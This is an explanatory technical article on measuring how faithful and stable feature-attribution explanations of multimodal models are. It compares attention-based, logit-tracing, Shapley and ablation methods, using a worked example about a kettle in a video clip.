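# Measuring the faithfulness and stability of feature-attribution explanations for multimodal models

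## What a feature attribution claims, and what would make it faithful or stable

A feature attribution is a set of scores, one for each part of a model's input, that measures how much each part contributed to a given output. Researchers usually display it as a heatmap, such as a photograph with the influential regions in warm colours or a sentence with the influential words shaded. Multimodal models take in several kinds of data, so the scored parts can be patches of an image, passages of text, or seconds of sound and video. Attributions are mainly used to check a model's output. Someone who asks a model about an hour of footage can look at the ten seconds with the highest scores instead of rewatching the whole hour. This only helps if the scores are right, and a heatmap can look convincing even when they are wrong. Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025), in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, reviewed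 studies of such explanations from January 2020 to January 2024 and found their evaluation largely unsystematic.

Suppose a model is given a 20-second clip of a woman standing in a kitchen with her back to the stove. At second 12, a kettle starts to whistle, steam rises from its spout, and she turns round. When asked what made her turn, the model answers "The kettle". Which parts of the clip did that answer depend on?

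### From a clip to a sequence of tokens

A language model operates on tokens, short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, and represents each one as a vector (a list of numbers). A multimodal model also converts pictures and sound into vectors of the same kind, so they all fit into one sequence. Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's openly available model does this. The vision encoder cuts each frame into patches 14 pixels wide and merges every 2×2 block of patches into one token, so a frame of 448×448 pixels yields 256 tokens. The model converts the soundtrack into a spectrogram, which records the energy at each pitch over time, and an audio encoder turns that into one token for roughly every 40 milliseconds. The model then alternates two seconds of visual tokens with the audio tokens for the same two seconds. Position numbers based on time indicate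 which visual and audio tokens occurred together.

The kitchen clip comes to 500 audio tokens and, at 256 visual tokens a second, about 5,000 visual tokens. These counts depend on the model's design. An audio token covers 80 milliseconds in Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) and 160 milliseconds in Qwen Team's *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), so the same soundtrack would be 250 tokens in the first and 125 in the second.

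A forward pass runs the sequence through the model's layers once and produces a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the vocabulary held only "kettle", "phone" and "dog", with logits 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs another forward pass to get the next token.

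Most of the measurements in this field use log-probabilities, here −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14. The probability of a whole response is a product over its tokens, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. For a response $y$ of $T$ tokens to an input $x$, the average log-probability per token is

$$\ell(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. A fall of 0.69 in $\ell$ means that the tokens have, on (geometric) average, half the probability they had before.

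Inside the layers, components called attention heads move information between positions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position $i$ as a weighted sum over that position and the earlier ones:

$$\text{Attn}(x_i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W.$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $W$ is a matrix that the model learned in training, and $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight. The weights of one head are never negative and sum to 1, but they can't be read directly as shares of responsibility, because the formula multiplies each weight by a vector, and a large weight on a short vector adds little. By the later layers, the vector at a position also contains information from other positions. Some recent models have fewer attention weights to inspect. Qwen3.8-Omni, for example,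 interleaves its attention layers with recurrent ones, which compress the preceding sequence into a state of fixed size.

### What gets a score

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) defines an attribution as a vector $\phi \in \mathbb{R}^d$ with one number for each of $d$ features. The researcher decides what the features are. A score for each of the 5,500 tokens in the kitchen clip would be hard to use, so *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) groups tokens into source units: about one second of audio or video, one image, or one passage of text. The clip then has 40 units, 20 of frames and 20 of sound, and the question gets no score. The choice of features limits what an explanation can show, since one score per second of video cannot distinguish the spout from the window behind it.

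An attribution also needs a target, which may be a word, a sentence or the whole response. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026), which studies speech recognition from sound and lip movements, computes a score for each pairing of an input feature with a generated token. The target can also be a contrast between two words. Ferrando and colleagues point out that words with similar meanings compete for probability, so the score for "kettle" mixes the reasons for naming that object with the reasons for preferring "kettle" to "teapot". Explaining the difference between the two words' logits separates these two sets of reasons.

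### Three levels of cost

Methods differ widely in how much computation they need beyond the run that produced the answer, and some need none. The attention weights already exist once the model has generated "The kettle", and adding up the weights on each second gives that second's score. Attention is the most common basis for explaining multimodal models, according to Kibria and colleagues. Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, objects that attention shows where signals go in the network but not whether they affected the prediction, since masking a region with high attention sometimes leaves the prediction unchanged.

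Other methods add a backward pass from the output to the input. A gradient is the rate at which a logit changes as an input vector changes slightly. Its length, $\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f_w(x) \rVert$ for token $i$ and output word $w$, can serve as the token's score, and one backward pass computes it for every token. But a gradient only describes small changes. If the model already gives "kettle" a probability near 1, a slight change to the soundtrack may do nothing even where removing the whistle would matter. Integrated gradients refines the method by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one, which takes more passes. Layer-wise relevance propagation instead divides the output score among the components of the layer below, then the layer below that, and so on down to the input, using rules that keep the total constant.

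The methods that need the most computation rerun the model with parts of the input removed. Leave-one-out hides each unit in turn and records the fall in log-probability. For the kitchen clip, that takes 40 extra forward passes, each over the full sequence. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, it took 41 extra passes per video question, 17 per audio question and 16 per question about a document. ContextCite instead hides random subsets of units, fits a linear model to the results and uses the model's coefficients as the scores. Yan and colleagues used 32 random subsets per question.

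### The Shapley value

Leave-one-out is known to underrate features that carry redundant information. If the steam alone would almost suffice for the answer, and so would the whistle, hiding either changes little, so both get low scores. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game, handles this case better. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made it a standard tool of machine learning. The paper showed that six existing attribution methods belong to one class and that this class has a unique solution with certain desirable properties.

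The parts of the input are the players, and the payoff $r(S)$ is the model's output when only the parts in the set $S$ are present. Let the players enter one at a time, in some order, and note how much the payoff rises when player $i$ comes in. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of that rise over all orders:

$$\varphi_i(r) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{P}\big(r(P_i \cup \{i\}) - r(P_i)\big),$$

where $P$ runs over the $n!$ orders of the $n$ players and $P_i$ is the set of players ahead of $i$.

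Suppose the two players are the frames and the soundtrack. For "The kettle", $\ell$ is −3.0 with neither, −1.0 with the frames alone, −0.8 with the sound alone and −0.4 with both. The frames add 2.0 if they enter first and 0.4 if they enter second, so their value is the average, 1.2. The sound adds 2.2 or 0.6, which averages to 1.4. The two values sum to 2.6, the gain from having neither to having both. Leave-one-out would assign 0.4 to the frames and 0.6 to the sound, leaving 1.6 of the gain unassigned.

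The Shapley value is the only scoring method that has all four of these properties: the scores add up to the whole gain, interchangeable players get equal scores, a player that never changes the payoff gets zero, and a player's score in the sum of two games is the sum of its scores in each.

Forty units have $2^{40}$ subsets, about 1.1 trillion, so in practice researchers evaluate only a sample. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, used 5,000 subsets per question to score every frame and every word for six video models. Even with sampling, the computation limited them to 50 or 60 questions from each dataset. For one model, LLaVA-Video, on questions about first-person video, the answer options received 70% of the total score, and the video and the question received 15% each. Blanking out the question raised accuracy from 72% to 76%. That is a difference of only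 two questions out of 50, but the lack of any loss is consistent with the question's low score. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, left several game-theoretic explainers out of their benchmark because the computation required grows exponentially with sequence length.

With two players there are only four subsets, so the exact Shapley value takes little compute. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026) treats video and audio as the two players and uses their exact values as a reference for scores that need even less compute. On a small Qwen2.5-Omni model, the share of attention on the video correlated with the video's Shapley value at 0.30 to 0.39, depending on which layers the attention weights came from. For audio, the correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.39 depending on the same choice. So a score computed from the forward pass cannot simply replace one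 computed by rerunning the model.

### What "cause" means here

Rerun methods rest on a plain notion of cause: change one thing in the input, hold everything else fixed, and compare the outputs. Agarwal writes the effect of a modality $m$ as

$$\Delta f_m = \lvert f(x) - f(x_{-m}) \rvert,$$

where $x_{-m}$ is the same input with a neutral reference, such as a blank image, in place of modality $m$. In the kitchen clip one might put silence in place of the whistle and keep the frames, the question and the words of the answer as they were. If $\ell$ then falls from −0.4 to −1.0, the whistle made a difference of 0.6 per token.

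This claim is narrow. The number is measured relative to silence, and might be different if the comparison used a barking dog in the same seconds instead. The claim concerns this model's output on this clip, so it gives no evidence about why the woman turned round. It also doesn't describe the steps between input and output. To study those steps, researchers intervene on components inside the network, using the same logic of changing one value and recomputing everything that depends on it.

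### Faithful, plausible, stable

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, which many earlier papers had conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's prediction. A heatmap is faithful if its scores match what the output depended on, in the causal sense above. One can test this by removing what the map highlights and checking how the output changes. Asking people whether the map looks right is not a test of faithfulness, because people who need the map don't already know how the model reached its answer.

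In Agarwal's medical example, a model diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes, and the heatmaps highlight the cloudy part of the lung and the word "cough". A clinician would find both plausible, but the model may have based its answer on the word alone. A useful explanation can also be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that shades random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would learn when to distrust the model, but the shading would have nothing to do with how the model reached its predictions.

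Stability is another separate property. An explanation is stable if it changes little when one repeats the run, or alters the input without altering the output. Two invented heatmaps show how an explanation can do well on one of these properties and badly on another. Suppose the kitchen clip opens with the caption "Kettle test no. 4" and the model takes its answer from that caption. The table divides the clip into four-second blocks, each covering both frames and sound.

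| | 0–4 s | 4–8 s | 8–12 s | 12–16 s | 16–20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in $\ell$ when the block is hidden | 2.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Where a person would point | | | | ✓ | |
| Map A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Map B | 0.96 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

Map A comes from a method that returns these same five numbers for every clip, so it is perfectly stable. It is also unfaithful, because it gives its highest score to a block that makes no difference. Real methods can have a milder form of this fault. Ferrando and colleagues cite experiments in which popular attribution methods were insensitive to changes in the model they were supposed to explain. Map B is faithful but implausible. A viewer judging by eye would probably discard it, although it is the map that exposes the shortcut.

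Instability is harder to interpret. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the demand for low instability to the assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. This assumption can fail. A little noise on the soundtrack might make the model rely on the steam instead of the whistle while its answer stays "The kettle", and a faithful map would then have to change. Repeated runs raise a simpler problem because models often sample their words at random from the probability distribution. A second run may therefore produce a different response, and its map would explain that response instead of the first.

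Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, not as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation approximates the computation and loses information, so a critic can always find a counterexample. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. Heatmaps lose information about interactions because they give each part a single number, as if the parts contributed independently. In the two-player example, the frames contribute 2.0 on their own and 0.4 when added to the sound. Their Shapley value of 1.2 is the average of these contributions and matches neither.

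## How an explanation is read from one forward pass

The explanations that need the least compute use numbers that a model computes anyway. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni has 28 layers with 28 attention heads each, so 784 heads assign attention weights across the sequence for each token the model generates. On the kitchen clip, this produces about 4.3 million weights for the word "kettle". A single-pass explanation must reduce these to one score for each of the clip's 40 units. The methods differ in which numbers they keep and how they combine them.

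### Attention mass

OmniTrace, the method of Yan and colleagues, averages the attention weights over all heads in the last third of the layers:

$$a_t(i) = \frac{1}{|L_{\text{late}}|\,H}\sum_{l \in L_{\text{late}}}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A_t^{(l,h)}(i).$$

Here $A_t^{(l,h)}(i)$ is the weight that head $h$ of layer $l$ puts on position $i$ when the model predicts token $t$, and $H$ is the number of heads per layer. OmniTrace then adds up this average over the positions in a source unit $S_j$ and the tokens in a generated sentence $C_k$:

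$$\text{mass}(S_j, C_k) = \sum_{i \in S_j}\;\sum_{t \in C_k} a_t(i).$$

The result is the unit's attention mass for that sentence, and the sentence scores are summed to give a score for the whole response. The formula has no fitted parameters, but Yan and colleagues chose it by comparing several settings on 200 video questions with one model. It doesn't need an extra forward pass. The standard attention code doesn't return the attention weights, so OmniTrace recomputes the ones it needs as the model generates each token.

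This toy example uses two units of the kitchen clip, the frames of second 12 (256 tokens) and the sound of second 12 (25 tokens), and assumes that the model has only two heads. When the model predicts "kettle", the weights are as follows.

| | Frames, second 12 | Sound, second 12 | Rest of the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Head 2 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.135 | 0.615 |

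By attention mass, the frames come out ahead of the whistle, 0.25 to 0.135.

OmniTrace also turns the scores into a short list of evidence by labeling each unit that scores at least 1.5 times the average of the other units of the same modality. For example, second 12 gets a label if the other 19 seconds of sound average 0.05, but no second gets one if all 20 score about the same. Because each unit is compared only with others of its modality, high scores for text passages can't keep images off the list.

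An older method finds the position with the highest attention weight for each generated token and counts it as a vote for the unit that contains it. This works for text, where a unit is a handful of tokens. But in the toy example, the frames' mass of 0.25 is spread over 256 positions, so each gets about 0.001. If the word "turn" in the question gets 0.03, that is about 30 times the weight of any one of those positions, even though the frames together hold eight times as much mass as the word.

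Yan and colleagues measured how much this matters on 1,000 questions about videos in which annotators had marked the relevant seconds. They used AUROC, the probability that a ranking places a marked second above an unmarked one, which is 0.5 for a random ranking. Votes for the top position scored 0.50 to 0.52 in every layer, so the top position carries almost no information about where people see the evidence in a video. Mass reached 0.60, which is still modest. When text positions could also receive votes, the question received about 98% of them. The AUROC comparison measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

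Adding up weights tends to give larger units higher scores, because they have more positions to sum over. Yan and colleagues measured this on questions about documents, each with 15 quotes. A text passage takes up a few dozen tokens and an image hundreds. The rank correlation between a quote's score and its size was 0.51, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the larger quote always scores higher. Some correlation is legitimate, because large quotes may matter more, but the effects that leave-one-out and ContextCite measured by hiding quotes correlated with size at only 0.09 and 0.14.

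Dividing each score by the number of tokens reverses the ranking in the toy example, giving 0.001 for the frames and 0.005 for the whistle. On the documents, it overcorrected for the size bias. The correlation with size became −0.60, and images made up only 11% of the top-ranked quotes, compared with 59% under the plain sum and 48% under leave-one-out. Yan and colleagues therefore kept the sum and reported the bias. The bias does not seem to affect the overall split between images and text. Images held 74% of the tokens in the quotes but received 47% of the mass, almost exactly their share of the effect that the perturbation methods measured.

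The length of the units can also change which part of a video or audio clip ranks highest, even though the mass of a four-second unit is the sum of the masses of its four seconds. Yan and colleagues merged one-second video units into four-second ones and again selected the top 20% of the clip. The two selections overlapped for half of the total time they covered, compared with 15% for random selections. Reports of such a map should therefore include the unit length.

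### Learned head weights

A plain average gives all attention heads equal weight, even though they behave differently. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which a language model generates the length of a player's shortest field goal from a report on an American football game. One head in layer 19 puts high weight on "27", "21" and "25", the three distances in the answer. Two other heads put their weight on seemingly unrelated parts of the report. Earlier work found that attention-based attribution was accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others.

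Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient and learns the coefficients from experiments. Like ContextCite, it hides random subsets of the input, but it fits the coefficients so that the weighted attention predicts how the probability of the response changes. The score of unit $S_j$ becomes

$$s(S_j) = \sum_{l,h} w_{l,h}\, m_{l,h}(S_j),$$

where $m_{l,h}(S_j)$ is the attention mass that one head puts on the unit. Once AT2 has learned the coefficients for a model, it can score a new response without hiding anything.

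Suppose that hiding the frames of second 12 lowers the log-probability of the answer by 0.10 per token and hiding the whistle lowers it by 0.60. Weights of −0.5 for head 1 and 3 for head 2 reproduce both numbers:

$$-0.5 \times 0.40 + 3 \times 0.10 = 0.10, \qquad -0.5 \times 0.06 + 3 \times 0.21 = 0.60.$$

The whistle now ranks first. Two free weights can match almost any two measurements, so this fit proves nothing. The useful test is whether the same weights also predict the effect of hiding units in other clips.

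Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, extended the idea from text, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues had studied, to models that reason at length about an image. Their system, vStream, divides the image into regions, typically 16 to 128, by clustering the features of DINOv3, a separate vision model. For each region and each reasoning step, it records the average attention weight of every head, which gives 1,152 numbers in a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. vStream averages over positions, whereas OmniTrace sums them, so a large region gets no automatic advantage. A linear formula with one weight per head then turns the numbers into a score. To fit the weights, Kang and colleagues hid 32 random sets of regions for each training example and maximised the Pearson correlation between the predicted and measured effects of hiding them.

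Multiplying all predictions by the same positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change this correlation. The toy weights −0.5 and 3 therefore fit just as well as −5 and 30. The scores show which regions should matter more than others, but not how much more in units of log-probability.

Two details of vStream affect how far one can trust its maps. It distributes each region's score over the patches according to DINOv3's attention map, so the fine detail in the heatmap comes from DINOv3 rather than the model under study. Kang and colleagues also trained vStream only on examples that the model had answered correctly, although users may be most interested in the wrong answers. They report that its predictions get worse partway through incorrect chains of reasoning.

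OmniTrace-trained, Yan and colleagues' variant of their own method, keeps the summed mass and the one-second units but learns a weight for each head, also from 32 random ablations per question. The learned scores correlated with quote size at 0.08, close to the figure for leave-one-out, so weighting the heads corrected the size bias that division had overcorrected. About half of the learned weights were negative, meaning that more attention from those heads goes with a smaller effect when attention from the other heads is held fixed. In the toy example, head 1 gives the frames far more attention than their effect justifies, and its negative weight cancels some of head 2's excess attention to them.

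The learned weights also show where the useful heads are. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the last third of the layers held 35% of the total absolute weight, about what an even spread would give. In MiniCPM-o 4.5, a model from another family, the figure was 18–21%. The layers that OmniTrace sums by default are therefore a poor choice for MiniCPM-o, and the default does much worse there in document tests that hide the quotes it ranks first.

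Learning the weights still requires perturbation, but the runs happen during training. Kang and colleagues masked each of about 2,000 training examples 32 times, which takes about 64,000 runs for each model. Leave-one-out takes 50 runs on an image with 50 regions, so training saves runs only after about 1,280 such images. It is therefore worthwhile for a model in daily use but not for one that someone wants to inspect a few times.

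### Tracing a logit back to its inputs

Attention weights leave out the values, which are the vectors that the heads multiply by those weights. A value may push the model towards "kettle", push it away, or have no effect on that word. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* introduces MALT (Multimodal Attribution via Logit Tracing), which takes the values into account. After the model has written its response, MALT runs the unaltered input and response through the model once more, records the internal states, and traces the logit of a chosen token backward through the layers. It therefore needs more computation than attention mass but, like attention mass, needs no altered inputs.

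The trace starts from the fact that a logit is an inner product,

$$z(y) = \langle R_y, x\rangle,$$

where $x$ is the model's final internal state and $R_y$ is a direction that belongs to the word $y$. The state is a running sum. Each layer adds the output of its attention heads and then the output of an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. MALT can therefore split the logit into what the last layer added and what was there before, and repeat this down to the first layer.

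The attention part splits neatly if one holds the attention weights at the values they had in this run. The contribution of position $p$ in layer $l$ is then

$$c^{l}(p) = \sum_h \alpha^{l,h}_p\,\langle r^{l,h}, v^{l,h}_p\rangle,$$

where $\alpha^{l,h}_p$ is the attention weight, $v^{l,h}_p$ is the value at that position, and $r^{l,h}$ is the traced direction as it applies to that head. The MLP is harder because it multiplies parts of its input together, and such a product doesn't belong to either part alone. MALT fixes the gate inside the MLP at its observed setting and divides each product equally between the two parts.

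Adding up the contributions over layers and positions gives

$$z(y) = C_V + C_A + C_Q + C_G + C_K + E + \epsilon,$$

with one term each for the video, the audio, the prompt and the text generated so far. $C_K$ collects constants built into the attention layers (biases) and whatever the heads read from the positions before the first image or sound. $E$ is a direct contribution from the input at the current position, and $\epsilon$ is rounding error. Over 74,771 generated tokens from nine models, the absolute value of $\epsilon$ averaged 0.041 logit units, or 0.11% of the logit.

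The trace starts from a particular word, so it can compare two words. Suppose head 2 is in the last layer, each unit is a single position, and the values push towards "kettle" and "phone" by the amounts in this table.

| | Weight | Contribution to "kettle" | Contribution to "phone" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 0.10 | 0.10 × 9 = 0.90 | 0.10 × (−2) = −0.20 | 1.10 |
| Sound | 0.21 | 0.21 × 10 = 2.10 | 0.21 × 6 = 1.26 | 0.84 |

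The whistle contributes more to "kettle" than the frames do, but it also supports "phone", since phones make high-pitched noises too. The frames contribute more to the choice between the two words.

The nine models captioned 300 videos. In the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni model, video supplied 41% of the logit and audio 5% for words that name the source of a sound, such as "baby". For words that describe the sound itself, such as "crying", the shares were 26% and 9%. Per thousand positions, though, audio contributed more than video for both kinds of word, because the model uses many more tokens for video. In the six models whose attention layers have biases, $C_K$, which has no source in the clip, made up between 38% and 88% of the logit.

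MALT credits the position a head reads from, even when the information came from somewhere else. If a model writes "Steam is rising, so it was the kettle", part of the credit for "kettle" goes to the word "steam" instead of the frames that show it. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with VTrace, which computes a direct score between every pair of tokens and adds up all the indirect paths. If the frames have a direct score of 0.02 for "kettle" and 0.5 for "steam", and "steam" has a direct score of 0.4 for "kettle", the path through "steam" adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, ten times the frames' direct score for "kettle".

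In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the evidence for the answer was an officer's cap. Direct scores ranked it 164th of 176 image patches, and the sum over all paths ranked it 2nd. They also found that image patches tend to rank below answer options and punctuation when a method scores image and text tokens together. VTrace corrects for this by masking the image alone, the text alone, and both together, so the corrected method requires altered inputs.

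Token activation maps (TAM), from Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, use neither attention weights nor gradients. TAM takes the final internal state at every image position and computes how strongly it points towards the word in question:

$$A_y = \big[F^v w_y\big]_+,$$

where $F^v$ holds the states, $w_y$ holds the output weights for the word, and the brackets set negative values to zero. Maps for related words tend to overlap, so that the map for "fork" also lights up the plate that the caption mentioned earlier. TAM subtracts a weighted average of the maps of earlier words and then applies a filter against isolated bright spots.

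The subtraction, which Li and colleagues call "estimated causal inference", does not change the input. If two words really depend on the same part of the image, it may remove genuine evidence. A position in these models receives information only from earlier positions, so when the image comes before the question, the raw map for "fork" would be the same whatever the question was. Li and colleagues tested whether the maps matched the outlines of objects, which is a test of plausibility. TAM scored 39.1 out of 100, and the method it builds on scored 30.1.

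### Why a single pass does not establish a cause

Attention should be informative because a head multiplies the signal from each region by that region's attention weight. As Kang and colleagues point out, the weight therefore controls how much of the signal gets through. If no later position gives a region any weight, masking that region cannot change the answer. However, a region can receive a lot of attention without affecting the output.

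This is partly because the model computes its attention weights before it picks a word, so the weights are the same for "kettle", "phone" and every other word in the vocabulary. Attention mass for "kettle" shows where the heads attended when the model produced that word, but it can't show why the model chose "kettle" over "phone". Learned head weights have the same limit. MALT and TAM avoid it by starting from a particular word.

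MALT has a different problem because it holds the attention weights fixed. If head 2 is blocked from attending to the whistle, its remaining weights must still sum to 1, so the weight on the frames rises from 0.10 to 0.10/0.79 ≈ 0.127, and their contribution to "kettle" rises from 0.90 to 1.14. The combined contribution of the two units then falls by 1.86, not the 2.10 that MALT attributes to the whistle, and the rest of the sequence gains weight too. In a real model, later layers would also receive different inputs and compute different weights. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* states that its contributions are not the total effect of removing a source, and its experiments with silenced sound and blacked-out video found shifts of this kind.

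The small reconstruction error shows only that the contributions add up to the logit, and many other ways of dividing the logit would add up just as well. For example, MALT divides each product in the MLP equally between its two parts, but it could give a share $\lambda$ to one part and $1-\lambda$ to the other, and the total would be exact for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Changing $\lambda$ changes the resulting percentages, most of all those of the generated text and $C_K$. Some conclusions held for every $\lambda$ tested in the paper, including that video contributes more than audio in all nine models. These conclusions are safer to rely on than any particular percentage.

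Learned head weights come closest to supporting a causal claim because they are trained on data from real interventions. For a new clip, however, the score is only a prediction of what hiding a unit would do. Kang and colleagues assume that attention and effect are linearly related, and they note that this assumption may not always hold.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention on a range of language tasks and found that attention weights often failed to correlate with gradient-based measures of importance. They also found very different attention weights that led to equivalent predictions. If the weights can change that much while the prediction stays the same, it is hard to call them the reason for the prediction.

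Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on how explanation is defined, and that a fair test must consider the whole model. They proposed four tests. The first replaces the learned attention with uniform weights to see whether attention matters for the task. The second trains the model several times from different random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. The third freezes the attention weights from one model and uses them in a diagnostic model. The fourth trains a whole model to give similar predictions with different attention. Such alternative attention weights existed, but they performed poorly in the diagnostic test. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the earlier work had not disproved the usefulness of attention, which is a weaker claim than saying that attention is faithful.

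*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone would insist on using attention to measure faithfully how much each input token mattered, when gradients, relevance propagation and perturbation exist for that purpose. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) considered the debate unlikely to end soon and noted that inconsistency between explanations is not limited to attention. Disagreement between attention and gradients doesn't by itself show which of them is wrong.

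Jain and Wallace and their critics argued mainly about recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time. Their conclusions don't carry over directly to a model with 784 heads, some of which may be informative when the average is not. AT2 and its successors also use attention differently, as raw data for predicting the effect of removing something, and anyone can check such a prediction by removing it.

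### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The alternatives to attention have limits too. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties that many people regard as strengths. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input $x$ and its average output on a baseline $\mu$:

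$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu} f(X).$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, the best-known family of methods based on Shapley values.

Suppose a user wants to know how the model responds to small changes in one feature, for example whether a slightly louder whistle would raise or lower the score for "kettle". The user has only the attribution to go by and must decide between two possible behaviours. Let the sensitivity be the worst-case probability of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and the specificity the worst-case probability of correctly sticking with the first. The main theorem states that

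$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

No rule based on a complete and linear attribution can have a sensitivity and specificity that add up to more than 1. A coin flip reaches that total, with 0.5 for each, and so does always choosing the second behaviour, with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

An example with a single feature shows why. Let the feature be the loudness of the whistle, with $x = 1$ in the clip and silence, $x = 0$, as the baseline. Two models both give "kettle" a score of 1 at silence and 3 at $x = 1$, so completeness forces the attribution to be 3 − 1 = 2 for both. In the first model, the score keeps rising with loudness. In the second, it climbs to 4 at half loudness and then falls. The attribution therefore cannot show whether making the whistle slightly louder would raise the score, as in the first model, or lower it, as in the second.

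The theorem holds under two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and part of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes that the user asks about. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near $x$ with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second condition. The theorem does not apply when the user knows that the model is linear, because most attribution methods identify a linear model correctly.

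These conditions make the result narrower than the paper's title suggests. It concerns changes near the current input, not replacement of a feature by its baseline. In the one-feature example, the attribution of 2 equals the fall in the score when silence replaces the whistle. This match is not guaranteed when several features interact, but that is a separate problem. The theorem also does not cover source units that are either present or hidden, because they take only two values. It covers continuous features and, by extension, those with more than a few values.

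The theorem also describes the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing at finding which direction to change a feature and at detecting whether the model was sensitive to it. Plain gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, and the gradient provably detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

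The theorem does not cover attention mass or MALT, because the attention mass of all units adds up to a share of attention, not to a difference in output, and MALT's terms add up to the logit itself, without a baseline. This does not mean they do better. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model and then running it many times on inputs altered to answer that question.

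## Testing an explanation by hiding what it points to

If a ranking correctly identifies what an output depended on, hiding the top-ranked parts of the input should make that output less likely. Anyone who can run the model can check this, whether the ranking comes from attention weights, a gradient or a person's guess. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test for language models that answer from a text. Yan and colleagues adapted it to images, audio and video.

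### The replay test

The version for audio and video has eight steps.

1. Record the model's response and keep it fixed.
2. Divide the input into source units, such as seconds of sound.
3. Rank the units by their attribution scores.
4. Hide the top-ranked units, up to a chosen share of the input (the budget), behind placeholders of the same length: black frames, silence, a black image or blank tokens.
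5. Replay the response: run the model on the altered input followed by the fixed response, and record the probability it gives to each token.
6. Do the same on the unaltered input. The difference in average log-probability is the drop.
7. Hide equally many random units, measure that drop too, and subtract it.
8. Average over many questions and compute a confidence interval.

For a set $\mathcal{H}$ of hidden units, the drop is

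$$\Delta(\mathcal{H}) = \ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x_{\setminus \mathcal{H}}),$$

where $x_{\setminus \mathcal{H}}$ is the input with those units hidden. The lift is what remains after step 7:

$$\text{lift} = \Delta(\text{top}) - \mathbb{E}\,\Delta(\text{random}).$$

In the kitchen clip, a budget of 20% means silencing four of the 20 seconds of sound. Suppose silencing the four top-ranked seconds lowers $\ell$ for "The kettle" from −0.4 to −0.9, a drop of 0.5, and silencing four random seconds lowers it by 0.1 on average. The lift is then 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

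The response has to stay fixed because, without the whistle, the model might write "Something on the stove" instead, and the two log-probabilities would then belong to different texts. A replay takes only one forward pass, since all the tokens are already known. But the model still uses the earlier words of the response when it scores the later ones. If a response mentions the kettle twice, the first mention makes the second easy to predict even without the whistle, so the average drop in log-probability over a long response can look small.

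ContextCite hides sentences in a text by deleting them, but deleting a second of sound would shift everything after it. A placeholder prevents that shift. AT2 and Kang and colleagues' vStream leave the input as it is and block attention to the hidden tokens. The choice of method can change the size of the drop.

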